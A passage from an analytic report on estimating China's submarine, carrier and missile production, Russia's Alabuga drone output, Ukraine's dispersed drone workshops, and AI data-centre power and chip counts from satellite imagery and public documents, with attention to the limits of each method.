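The method is less certain at the Bohai yard in Huludao, in the north-east, which builds nuclear submarines in covered halls. Khanna (2024), in *The Nuclear Submarine Building Capacity of China's Bohai Shipyard*, measured the halls on Google Earth and estimated how many building bays each contains. The hall from the 1960s has four. On land reclaimed from the sea between 2008 and 2015, the yard finished a 12-bay hall of 288 by 135 m in 2019 and an eight-bay hall of 315 by 130 m in 2021. These tripled the total floor area of the assembly halls, from 38,500 m² to about 118,000 m². Khanna assumes that the larger bays in the 2021 hall are for ballistic missile submarines and those in the 2019 hall are for smaller attack submarines. He identified a nearby building as the one where workers handle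 reactor fuel, because an image from October 2017 showed its double walls before the roof went on.

Khanna also lists the bays and output of other nuclear submarine yards. The last column of the table shows what Bohai's 20 new bays would produce at each yard's output per bay.

| Yard | Bays | Submarines a year | Output of 20 bays at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Boat, US | 2 | 0.7 | 7 |
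| Newport News, US | 3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Sevmash, Russia | 9 | 2 to 3 | 4.4 to 6.7 |
| Barrow, UK | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Bohai, old hall | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The results vary from 1.5 to 7 boats a year, too wide a range to be very useful. Barrow's low figure probably reflects how few submarines Britain orders, which cannot be determined by measuring a hall.

Khanna therefore relied on launch dates. He listed six launches of attack submarines from the new halls between May 2022 and July 2024 (he prints the last two dates as 2023, evidently by mistake). The last three came about four months apart, a rate of three a year, which he thought might rise to four with practice. He scaled this rate down from 12 bays to eight, which gave 2 to 2.7 ballistic missile submarines a year, and then cut it to 1.5 to 2 because they are more complex. His total is 4.5 to 6 nuclear submarines a year.

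The estimate assumes that output grows with the number of bays, but the two new halls share other facilities. Khanna found no separate workshops for hull sections at the eight-bay hall, so both halls presumably depend on the same two workshops and the same reactor-fuelling building. Finished boats from both halls go through one 194 m painting shed and one launch dock. If any of these facilities is already busy all year, more bays will not produce more submarines.

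### Counting submarine launches

Workers assemble submarines indoors, but each one has to cross open ground to reach the water. At Bohai, a submarine leaves the assembly hall on rails, enters a shed for paint and sound-absorbing tiles, and then rolls about 900 m to a pontoon in a dock. The yard floods the dock, and the submarine floats off and moves to a pier for fitting out. In *China launches second possible Type 093B hull*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Biggers used these steps to date a launch to between 11 January 2023, when a submarine was on the pontoon, and 18 January, by which time it was at the pier.

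The Type 093B is an attack submarine that carries cruise missiles. Naval News' *Reviewing The Chinese Navy In 2025* estimates that Bohai had launched seven by late 2025, counting from 2022, when public images first confirmed that the yard was building the type. That is about two a year over roughly three and a half years. Naval News searched free images at 10 m resolution and consulted observers who had sharper ones, two of whom agreed that seven was reasonable.

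As a check on its estimate, Naval News cited the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military, quoting it as listing four launches between May 2022 and January 2023. That would be six a year, and it conflicts with Biggers, who counted the January 2023 boat as only the second from the new halls. The period probably ran to January 2024. Khanna also counts four launches by then, and the rate would be a little over two a year, in line with Naval News's estimate.

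Naval News warned that its count could be too high or too low. Public imagery is incomplete and may have missed some launches. Older submarines also return to the same dock for repairs, and an observer could mistake one for a new boat. The boats are hard to tell apart because China does not paint hull numbers on the sails of its ballistic missile submarines, as Bellingcat's *China Launches Additional Type 094 SSBNs* (2018) noted.

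Other counts of the Type 093B differ. The figure from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, is in Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026). The US Navy's figure is in its intelligence director's *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026).

| Source | Type 093B submarines launched | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna | 6 | May 2022 to July 2024 |
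| Naval News | 7 | 2022 to late 2025 |
| Brookes | at least 6 of an expected 8 | 2022 to March 2026 |
| IISS | 9 | 2022 to February 2026 |

At Khanna's pace of one launch every four months, the yard would have launched ten boats by November 2025, but nobody counted that many. Either the yard slowed down after July 2024 or some of the launches he counted were older boats leaving the dock after repairs. He took his launch data from an internet forum, so the second explanation is quite possible.

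Analysts also disagree about how many ballistic missile submarines China has launched. IISS researchers found six Type 094s at four sites in images from early 2026. They reasoned that others must have been on patrol or under cover for repairs, and concluded that China had almost certainly launched a seventh in 2024 and an eighth in 2025. Naval News saw no sign of new ones in images from 2025. Brookes counted six in service and expected two more by 2027, which would fit the IISS view if the two new boats were still on trials.

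These boats bring the IISS total for 2021 to 2025 to ten nuclear submarines. The total for the previous five years was three, according to Army Recognition's *China surpasses US in nuclear submarine production*. The ten boats average two a year, less than half of what Khanna estimates the yard could build.

### What a roof hides

A hall with 12 bays looks the same from above whether it contains 12 hulls or two, and there are few clues to what is inside until a submarine comes out. Sutton's *Probable First Image Of New Nuclear Submarine Under Construction In China* identified what appeared to be a hull section outside Bohai's new halls before any boat had emerged from them. When the first boat appeared in spring 2022, Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that there was speculation it was a next-generation submarine, while one expert thought it might be a test platform for new reactors.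 Analysts now regard it as the first Type 093B.

A new class of submarine can go unrecognised even after launch. On 9 February 2026, free images with 10 m resolution showed a submarine in the launch dock at Bohai, apparently another Type 093B. Sharper images showed a new design with an X-shaped tail, according to Naval News' *First Chinese Type 09V Nuclear Powered Attack Submarine Appears At Bohai* (2026). It was about as long as the older boats, at 110 to 115 m, but wider, at 12 to 13 m. A hull of that size is about 11 pixels long and little more than one pixel wide in the free images, so a few extra metres of width would hardly show. The owners of the sharper images did not allow Naval News to publish them, so the site used a drawing and later added a radar image from Umbra.

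Another new submarine appeared beside the Jiangnan yard in Shanghai at the end of May 2026. It was about 120 m long and had almost no sail, the tower that rises from a submarine's back. Naval News' *New Mystery Submarine Signals China's Rapid Undersea Expansion* described it as previously unreported and unexpected. It was so large that nuclear power seemed likely, although Jiangnan had never built a nuclear submarine. It also cast doubt on the February identification, since either boat could be the long-awaited Type 095 attack submarine.

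Outsiders learned of the Shanghai boat only when it was in the water, so the detection lag was the entire construction period. Kirchberger (2023) notes in *China's Submarine Industrial Base* that this sometimes happens with new Chinese types. The halls gave much earlier warning. Observers of Bohai could see the yard reclaim land from 2008, begin the new buildings in 2015 and finish the 12-bay hall in 2019, more than two years before a submarine came out of it.

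### The aircraft carrier at Dalian

At Dalian, in the north-east, CSSC is building China's fourth aircraft carrier in an open dry dock, where satellites can follow the work. The earliest clue was a large steel structure in the yard. Station HYPO's *China is working on an enormous aircraft carrier* (2025) includes an image from 12 December 2023 in which snow outlines two long tracks on the structure. Observers took the tracks for aircraft catapult trenches, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton cautioned that the structure was not part of the ship and suggested only that the yard was preparing to build carriers. Public discussion of the structure began in February 2025, 14 months after the image was taken, as TWZ's *Structure At Chinese Shipyard May Point To China's Next Aircraft Carrier's Capabilities* shows. By October 2026 the structure had disappeared, according to PortNews' *China could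 launch first nuclear-powered aircraft carrier in 2027*, and it may have been only a test piece.

Work on the hull probably began in early 2025. The Space Review's *Dragonship* describes how amateur observers followed it. In May they saw keel supports laid out on the dock floor in the outline of a very large ship. Two hull sections were under construction by August, and workers had joined them by mid-October. In November two square compartments appeared, each about 15 m across.

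In *A New Supercarrier Emerges*, Funaiole, Hart and colleagues (2026) compared images of China's next aircraft carrier taken during 2026 with evidence on its design. According to Infomarine, they measured the hull at 286 by 46 m in May. By October it was 322 m long. Using other images, Trevithick (2026) estimated its length at about 320 m in August in *China's Next Aircraft Carrier Is Taking Shape*, while an anonymous analyst quoted in UA.News' *China may launch fourth aircraft carrier in 2027* measured 327 m. The last three measurements differ by about 2%, and the ship will be longer and much wider once it has a flight deck.

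The hull's internal layout identified it as a carrier, because carriers have many small compartments rather than the large open cargo holds of merchant ships. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *A New Supercarrier Emerges*, a summary of the CSIS study, adds that the hull matches earlier Chinese carriers at the same stage and stands in the dock where Dalian refitted the first carrier and built the second. The dock's history is weaker evidence than the layout, because CSSC's docks also hold merchant ships.

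The square compartments suggest nuclear propulsion, since American carriers have similar ones for their reactors. In late 2025 Rahmat wrote in *China begins construction of nuclear-powered aircraft carrier* (Janes) that the shielding probably combined boron compounds with dense metals. This is presumably an inference from how other navies build reactors, because a satellite image can show thick, layered walls but hardly what they are made of. According to The Space Review, proof should come when the ship's control tower is installed, because a nuclear ship needs no exhaust openings there. Chinese officials have acknowledged a fourth carrier but have not disclosed its propulsion.

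The detection lag was short if work began in early 2025. Amateurs suspected a carrier within months, and Janes announced one under construction in less than a year. Observers already expected a carrier and knew which docks were large enough to build one, an advantage nobody had at Yumen. The dock also has no roof, so satellites could see the work.

The dock also limits how fast China can build carriers. In October 2026 the CSIS team judged that the ship was about as far along as the *Fujian* had been in May 2021, about a year before its launch. If the new ship launches in late 2027, it will have occupied the dock for about two and a half years. The Pentagon expects China to want six more carriers by 2035. The *Fujian* took more than three years to enter service after its launch, so the last of the six would have to launch by about 2032. One dock could launch three by then. Funaiole and colleagues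 similarly conclude that China must soon build at least two carriers at a time, and they name Jiangnan as the most likely second yard.

### Warships and merchant ships in the same yards

Floor area and dock length give only an upper limit on naval output, because the same yards also build merchant ships. A CSIS image of Changxing Island from December 2023 shows a navy troopship near a container ship for a French company. Images can show this mixture but seldom reveal who owns a yard or ordered a ship.

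In *Ship Wars*, Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2025) combined satellite images with two commercial databases and Chinese-language documents. They sorted all 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024 into four tiers by how closely each is tied to the military. The study drew on over 4,500 shipbuilding records, according to CSIS's *Murky Waters*.

| Tier | Which yards | Number | Share of China's merchant tonnage |
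|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 17% |
| 2 | other CSSC yards | 23 | 23% |
| 3 | yards of other state-owned companies | 46 | 24% |
| 4 | private and foreign-owned yards | 226 | 36% |

Ownership records can separate most of the tiers. Satellite images are most useful for telling tier 1 from tier 2, because a warship in the dock shows that a CSSC yard does naval work. The absence of warships is weaker evidence that a yard does none. The researchers found no direct evidence of naval production at tier 2 yards but thought these yards might make parts or hull sections for tier 1, which would be hard to recognise from above.

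Four shipbuilding centres, all in tier 1, launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, displacing over 550,000 tons in total. In the same period they built merchant ships totalling 19 million gross tons. Displacement measures a ship's weight and gross tonnage its internal volume, so the navy's share of the work can't be calculated from these two figures. Warships also take far more labour for their size. *Ship Wars* cites an estimate that one aircraft carrier takes as much work to build as ten supertankers.

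In *Charting a New Course*, his testimony to Congress, Funaiole (2026) said that his team had found no practical way to separate commercial from military activity at many of the leading yards. He argued that merchant orders probably help to pay for shared facilities, and that China could use its commercial yards to replace losses in a long war. He acknowledged that merchant ships and warships need different designs and methods, so mixing them may make a yard less efficient. A yard that gave up merchant work could probably not use all of that capacity to build warships.

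### Limits other than docks

Brookes told a congressional commission that new facilities at three yards had tripled the capacity of the construction halls and more than doubled China's capacity to produce submarines. In Naval News's assessment, Bohai could build many more submarines than it does. These claims may well be correct, but they describe what the yards could do with enough orders, workers and parts.

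Orders can limit a yard's output or fill it with other work. Wuchang Shipbuilding in Wuhan is the main builder of China's conventional submarines. In 2025 it seems to have worked mostly on an export contract and launched three boats for Pakistan, while construction of conventional submarines for China's own navy appeared to slow. An analyst who counted launches without knowing the customer would have attributed Pakistan's boats to China's navy.

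Engine supply may also limit shipbuilding. Funaiole cites arms-transfer data indicating that Chinese factories made, under licence, 144 French-designed diesel engines for 72 frigates and probably 66 German-designed ones for 33 destroyers. That is two per ship, but satellite images cannot show how many engines a factory has ready. Because China makes these engines itself, a foreign embargo would probably not stop production at once, though it could affect parts or later designs.

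After a launch, the navy still has to fit out the ship, test it and train a crew. Naval News had counted seven Type 093B submarines by late 2025 but thought that only two or three might be in service. A RAND researcher quoted by UA.News expects the new carrier's reactors to complicate its completion, so the delay may be longer for that ship. Forecast International's *Production and Power* (2026) accepts that China launched ten nuclear submarines and America seven between 2021 and 2025, but argues that a higher launch rate does not by itself end American dominance under the sea.

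## Missile and drone factories in China, Russia and Ukraine

Unlike shipyards, which need deep water, weapons factories can stand almost anywhere, so outsiders first have to find them. What they can then learn from satellite images depends mostly on the product and the building. China's missile plants often have safety features that stand out from above. Russia's main attack-drone factory occupies ordinary industrial halls, which outsiders identified from documents and officials' statements. Ukraine assembles most of its small drones in workshops inside existing buildings, so there is no construction to see.

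### How CNN found China's missile plants

In November 2025, CNN's *A new arms race* described 136 Chinese sites, 99 linked to missile production and 37 that were Rocket Force bases. Since early 2020, 65 of the production sites and 22 of the bases had expanded, or 64% of the total. The sites had added about 2 million m² of floor space by late 2025. If that figure covers all 87 expanded sites, they added an average of about 23,000 m² each, or roughly three football pitches.

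CNN's reporters collected public information on China's two big state-owned missile makers, CASC (the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation) and CASIC (the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation), and on their subsidiaries. They also read government notices about building projects, then looked for the sites on maps and in satellite images. More than a dozen of the sites had not been reported before.

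A 2025 notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province belonging to CASC's 4th Academy, the main contractor for solid-fuel rockets. Other notices gave its size and rough location, from which the reporters worked out the exact coordinates. The project was at an early stage, but images already showed blast walls like those at other missile plants.

This method avoids the broad-area search that Yumen required, because the notices narrow the search to a few square kilometres. But it would miss a factory that belonged to an unknown company and that no notice mentioned, so 99 production sites is probably an undercount.

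The floor-space total may also include buildings that have little to do with missiles. CNN's list covers research and test centres as well as factories, and CASC also builds China's space rockets. For sites without obvious visual clues, CNN relied on ownership, partnerships and secretive locations, and claimed only that the sites were at least partly related to weapons.

CNN measured how much building area each site had added each year since 2020. An overhead image shows a building's outline, so to calculate the floor space of a tall building, an analyst must also estimate the number of storeys. CNN found that the pace of expansion at the production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and suggested that China was responding to the war. The timing is only weak evidence for this, since a factory built in 2023 may have been planned before the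 invasion.

### Blast walls, casting pits and test stands

Missile plants are easier to recognise than most factories because they are laid out to limit damage from explosions. To make a solid-fuel motor, workers mix the fuel ingredients into a thick paste, pour it into the motor casing and let it harden. The casing often stands in a *casting pit*, a well in the factory floor. A large batch of fuel could explode and destroy neighbouring buildings, so planners space the buildings widely and separate them with concrete walls or earth banks, called berms.

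*Saudi expanding missile factory to build long-range, more powerful missiles* (2026) reports that Sam Lair and Michael Duitsman of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, used these features to follow a missile plant at al-Duwadimi in Saudi Arabia. In Planet images taken between April 2025 and September 2026, they identified a new building with casting pits, flanked by what looked like protective walls, and concluded that Saudi Arabia was preparing to make larger missiles. They presumably saw the pits before a roof covered them.

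Another signature is the test stand, which holds a rocket motor in place while engineers fire it. Test stands are usually in remote spots with a clear area where the exhaust can escape, and repeated firings may scorch the ground. CNN also saw what appeared to be parts of intercontinental missiles on the tarmac at some Chinese sites, and sections of old rockets in weedy lots.

Other missile facilities have no such features. A test site in Sanyuan county, in the mountains near Xi'an, looks nondescript from above. CNN identified it from a notice showing that a CASC subsidiary and a university under US sanctions were involved in its construction. According to a university notice, the site can simulate flight conditions, which is useful for developing hypersonic weapons.

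Nuclear weapons plants also have features that analysts can recognize in satellite images. *Deep in China's mountains, nuclear revival takes shape in remote facilities* (Buckley and Chang, February 2026) describes sites in Sichuan that Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, studied for The New York Times. Experts believe the plant at Pingtong makes plutonium cores for warheads. It has a double fence and a 110 m ventilation stack, and workers have recently added vents and heat dispersers. Its location has been known for decades, so Babiarz could concentrate on what had changed.

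### Why floor space does not give missiles a year

The slowest stage of production limits a missile factory's output, as with the shared workshops at Bohai. For example, a factory that could cast 200 motors, obtain 120 guidance units and assemble 500 missiles a year would finish only 120 missiles a year, and a second assembly hall would not change that. The images therefore do not support the claim, which experts made to CNN, that the added floor space could lead to exponential growth in production capacity for certain missiles.

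Time also limits output at some stages more than space does. If each motor had to harden in its pit for two weeks, one pit could produce at most 26 motors a year, much as a hull that occupies a dock for two years limits a shipyard's output. An analyst who knew the number of pits and the hardening time could calculate an upper limit on output. Floor space alone gives no such limit, because the same 10,000 m² might hold pits, offices or spare parts.

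A Beijing site that helps produce the DF-26, a missile that can reach the American base on Guam, has grown by nearly 50% since 2020, according to CNN. The Pentagon estimated in December 2024 that the missile stock of China's Rocket Force had grown by 50% in four years. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the first figure covers buildings at one site and the second covers many kinds of missile.

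Satellite images are more informative when finished products stand outdoors and can be counted. Militarnyi's *China Increases Production of Launchers for DF-26 Ballistic Missiles* reports that Janes found 59 DF-26 launchers in images of the Beijing Xinghang plant. Janes estimated that the plant assembled at least 72 launchers in 2023 and 2024, or about three a month. The number of missiles can't be read directly from these figures because a launcher can fire more than one.

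Warheads never stand outdoors, so analysts cannot count them from satellite images. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard who examined Babiarz's findings, told Buckley and Chang that the images showed the plants expanding but not how many warheads they had made, and that some of the changes might be safety upgrades.

### How outsiders identified the Alabuga drone factory

Russia makes most of its long-range attack drones at Alabuga, a special economic zone near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. The main product is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia calls the Geran-2. It carries a warhead of up to 90 kg and explodes at its target.

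Russia's Yelabuga drone factory was converted from an earlier project, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026). Work on two halls of 38,000 m² each started as early as March 2021, almost a year before the invasion of Ukraine, and the halls were largely complete on the outside by April 2022. In August 2022 crews began to pave driveways and lorries delivered equipment. CSIS takes this to be the start of the conversion into a drone plant, although new paving and lorries would also be normal at a civilian factory.

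The first public clue came in November 2022, when The Washington Post revealed that Iran and Russia had secretly agreed to assemble Iranian drones on Russian soil (Seltzer and Caves, 2024, *Alabuga Drone Plant*). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies weapons programmes, then looked for the plant. Its report *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga* named Albatross, a Russian company that had announced a drone factory at Alabuga in January 2023 and was recruiting staff. The institute found no direct connection to Iran. It later emerged that Albatross made its reconnaissance drones in the same building as the Iranian Shahed drones, so the institute had found the right industrial park but could not prove it at the time.

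On 9 June 2023 the White House released satellite images of two buildings in the zone and said the drone plant could be fully operational in early 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Is Building an Attack-Drone Factory With Iranian Supplies, US Says* (2023). Maxar took the published picture on 4 April, according to its caption in L'Orient Today's *Russia working to produce Iranian drones next year* (2023). Ukrainian reporters soon matched the picture to a map and identified a company registered in the zone, as described in the Center for Journalist Investigations' *Who and Where Will Produce Iranian Attack Drones in Russia* (2023).

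US officials were still cautious, saying the plant "will probably be built" at that location, according to The Independent's *White House accuses Iran of helping Russia build a drone factory*. The two halls had been standing for a year by then, and Seltzer and Caves write that production was already under way in June 2023. CSIS dates regular production to about September 2023, also earlier than the American forecast.

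The detection lag was therefore about ten months, from the conversion in August 2022 to the White House release. Counted from the first ground works, it was 27 months, but nobody could have identified the building as a drone factory during the first part of that time because it was not yet meant to be one.

### What the leaked documents added

In August 2023 The Washington Post reported, from leaked internal documents, that Russia planned to make 6,000 drones by September 2025. Workers at Alabuga would first assemble complete kits from Iran, then build the airframes and fit Iranian parts, and finally make most of each drone in Russia.

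In a second leak, in February 2024, a group called Prana posted files describing an order for 6,000 "Dolphin 632 boats" and a later output of up to 10,000 a year (Defense One, 2024). The parts list for the boats included avionics, rocket-assisted take-off and an anti-jamming system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (2024) also found that Russia disguised the project as motorboat manufacturing. Recruiters told young workers about Albatross's drones, which the company advertised for civilian use, but not about the Shaheds.

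Satellite images could not have revealed the size of the order, the schedule or the code name. But once analysts knew from the documents what the halls were for, they could use images to check whether the plan was on track. One winter image in the Institute's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* shows much less snow on the roofs of the two drone halls than on any of the surrounding buildings, presumably because the halls were heated.

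Russia's precautions made the site easier to follow. In June and July 2023 crews hung metal netting over the roofs of both halls to stop Ukrainian drones, and by September a security wall surrounded them. Covered walkways later hid people moving between buildings, but analysts could tell from the walkways which buildings belonged to the factory. When crews extended the wall around two new halls in February 2025, CSIS took this as a clear sign that the halls made drones.

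The plant had no earth-covered stores in 2022. By September 2025 workers had built a concrete one of about 36 by 23 m, and a second seemed to be under construction in February 2026. Such stores normally hold explosives, so CSIS suggests that these may hold warheads.

### How fast Alabuga grew

The table lists the production and support halls for which CSIS gives a floor area. The numbers in the first column are CSIS's labels. The dates come from comparing images, so they may be off by weeks or months.

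| Halls | Floor area | Work began | Shell complete | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two halls | 76,000 m² | March 2021 | April 2022 | about September 2023 |
| No. 5 | 38,500 m² | August 2022 | April 2023 | by April 2024 |
| No. 11 (three warehouses) | 52,200 m² | February 2023 | September 2023 | about June 2024 |
| No. 6 | 21,000 m² | November 2023 | October 2024 | by August 2025 |
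| Nos. 8 and 9 | 41,600 m² | March 2024 | September 2024 | not dated |
| No. 7 | 22,800 m² | April 2024 | July 2024 | not dated |
| No. 15 (four warehouses) | 71,200 m² | April 2025 | by February 2026 | not dated |

Builders finished the shells of most halls in three to eleven months. Halls 5, 6 and 11 then took another nine to twelve months to come into use, so monthly checks of the site would have detected each one long before it added to output.

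The halls in the table add up to about 323,000 m². CSIS gives 2.82 km² for the whole drone complex, which has grown from two buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116. Most of the difference is probably roads, yards, car parks and housing rather than factory floor.

The amount of housing shows roughly how many workers are planned for the plant. By February 2026, CSIS had counted 67 finished housing units, enough for about 20,000 people, and two projects under construction that may reach 78 buildings. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) counted 244 new accommodation buildings under construction in satellite images. The two counts probably cover different areas, and CSIS included only housing that it associated with the drone factory.

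Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares* (2026) reports that the zone grew by 3.4 km² between May 2025 and May 2026, based on Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's comparison of images from those months. The expansion includes new hangars and housing. In April 2026, crews began work on more than 450 additional hectares across a motorway. Other companies also operate in the zone, so not all of this construction is for drones.

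### How analysts estimate Alabuga's output

Ukraine reports how many drones Russia launches, which gives analysts an unusual way to estimate production. The Institute for Science and International Security used these reports for its estimates (Albright and Faragasso, 2024, *Imagery Update*). If Russia launches drones soon after making them, the number launched, minus those bought from Iran, is roughly the number built.

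By April 2024 the Institute estimated that Alabuga had supplied about 4,500 drones and was making almost 20 per working day, twice the contracted rate. At that pace it would have supplied about 6,400 by mid-September, when Ukraine's foreign ministry put total launches at 8,060. Deliveries from Iran and drones from other Russian factories could explain the difference.

The method can overcount a factory's drones because it cannot tell them from another factory's if they look alike. Kupol, a company in Izhevsk, makes the Garpiya, which closely resembles the Shahed. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* describes documents seen by Reuters that put Kupol's output at 2,000 in 2024 and project over 6,000 for 2025. Stockpiling causes an undercount, since drones in storage do not appear in the launch figures.

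Later estimates are much higher. NV's *Kremlin scrambles to defend Yelabuga Shahed drone plant after strikes* cites CNN's figure of more than 5,700 Shaheds between January and September 2024. TWZ's *Russia Is Expanding Its Long Range Strike Drone Network* mentions earlier estimates of about 2,000 a month and a possible output of over 50,000 in 2026. The next table converts the figures to monthly rates, assuming 21.7 working days a month.

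| Estimate | Period | Drones a month |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rate, in Seltzer and Caves | to September 2025 | about 220 |
| Institute for Science and International Security | April 2024 | about 430 |
| CNN, in NV | January to September 2024 | about 630 |
| TWZ | 2026, possible | over 4,200 |
| CSIS, from other reports | early 2026 | over 5,500 |

Alabuga is a good test of floor space as a measure of capacity, because estimates of both floor space and output exist for two dates. In April 2024 the halls in use covered about 114,500 m². Excluding the four newest warehouses, they covered at most 252,000 m² by February 2026, or 2.2 times as much. Estimated output rose almost 13 times over the same period, from 430 to 5,500 drones a month.

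An analyst who assumed in 2024 that output would grow with floor space would have predicted about 950 drones a month for 2026. Even if actual output in 2026 were half what CSIS reports, that prediction would be too low by a factor of almost three. Additional shifts, more machines in the same halls and parts from outside suppliers could explain the difference, but most of these changes would not be visible in satellite images. CSIS cautions that images alone cannot confirm production rates.

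Russia eventually gave up much of the secrecy. By July 2025, state television had shown drones on the assembly line in what it called the world's biggest drone factory (RNZ, 2025). The location was already well known, and Ukraine had attacked the zone several times. Russia is now building two rings of towers around the main halls and could hang metal mesh between them, according to NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*.

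### Ukraine's workshops

Ukraine has more reason than Russia to avoid large factories because all of its territory is within range of Russian missiles. It publishes production totals but keeps factory locations secret. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025, and that June President Volodymyr Zelensky said the industry could make over 8 million drones a year with enough funding. Outsiders cannot check these government figures with satellite images.

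Most of the drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through a video link, and one person can assemble them at a bench. If 500 workshops shared an order for 4.5 million, each would have to make 9,000 a year, or 30 a day over 300 working days. If one drone takes two hours to assemble and test, eight people can do the work in a room of about 100 m². The 500 rooms would cover 50,000 m² in total, less than the first two halls at Alabuga.

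A small Ukrainian drone workshop can be in a basement, an office block or a former school. Setting one up involves no land clearing or new roof that change detection could pick up, and a few more vans and cars outside would not stand out in a town. After a Russian strike, a satellite image might show a burnt roof, but not whether the building had held drones.

Dispersal makes production less efficient. If a test rig can check 200 drones a day, a single factory making 15,000 a day needs 75 rigs. Splitting that output among 500 workshops takes 500 rigs, one for each workshop, and each is idle 85% of the time. The same applies to any machine that is faster than one small workshop needs. Managers also have to move parts between sites and keep quality consistent across hundreds of teams. But a missile that destroys one workshop stops only 0.2% of production.

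The supply of parts is harder to disperse. A quadcopter has four motors, so building 4.5 million a year takes 18 million motors, as well as batteries, cameras and radios. If these parts come from a few foreign suppliers or through a few warehouses, an enemy can still find or interrupt the supply. Kupol's growth depended on a steady supply of Chinese engines, according to documents that Reuters saw. Seltzer and Caves used commercial trade data to trace imports of machine tools and electronics by companies connected to Alabuga. Such data could also reveal a dispersed industry that satellites would miss, though it would identify the buyers and not necessarily the workshops.

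Large weapons are also less suited to dispersal. A Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kg, while the motor of a big ballistic missile weighs many tonnes. Workers need cranes to move such a motor and must fill it at a safe distance from other buildings, which is why missile plants have the walls and berms that CNN looked for. Drones of the Shahed's size fall in between, because they fit in ordinary halls. CSIS thinks that Russia may build its next drones at a second location, either a new plant or a converted light-industrial plant. A conversion would involve no ground works, so outsiders would probably need another leak to find it.

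## AI data centres

An AI data centre is a group of buildings filled with chips that train or run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, which makes them the closest existing example of very fast construction driven by AI. Their owners usually announce them, so outsiders seldom have to find the sites. Owners disclose much less about their installed power and computing capacity, which researchers estimate from satellite images.

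Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes such estimates in a free database. Data centres are easier to recognise than the drone halls at Alabuga because their chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof.

### From an image to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start with a location, usually from a company announcement, a news report or another database. If a report names only a county, they search the county in Google Earth and free Sentinel-2 images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

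Analysts next check that the building is a data centre. A warehouse can be the same size and have a flat roof, but it lacks the combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. American substations stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out of it. Permits can also help identify American data centres, which normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application may also name the owner and the number of planned buildings.

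The researchers then count the cooling units, and the fans on each, in images with pixels of 30 cm or less. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they focus on cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, whereas a cooling tower has a few large ones. From the specifications of hundreds of products, the team derived formulas that predict a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. Two more formulas convert capacity to power:

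IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

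The formula predicts 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 211.7 MW at the standard conversion of 3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 W per ton. The two figures differ by less than 1%. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 MW.

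The last step converts megawatts to chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment besides the AI chips. It is 1.74 for one of Nvidia's standard servers, the GB200 NVL72. Satellites can't show which chips are inside, so the researchers usually infer the type from the chips the company had acquired by the previous quarter. To compare sites, they express the total in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

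### One building at Abilene

Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, shows how errors carry through these steps. Epoch AI has six estimates of one building's facility power, some from reported figures and some from its own cooling and chip formulas. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The table converts the lowest, chosen and highest values to chips, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 and Nvidia B200 chips, which each draw 1,200 W in these servers and are equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

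| | Lowest | Chosen | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 139 MW | 147 MW | 190 MW |
| IT power | 99 MW | 105 MW | 136 MW |
| Chips | 47,500 | 50,000 | 65,000 |
| H100e | 119,000 | 126,000 | 163,000 |

Epoch AI lists the whole site at 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100e, or about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, a 105 MW building would hold about 130,000 H100e, close to the figure in the middle column.

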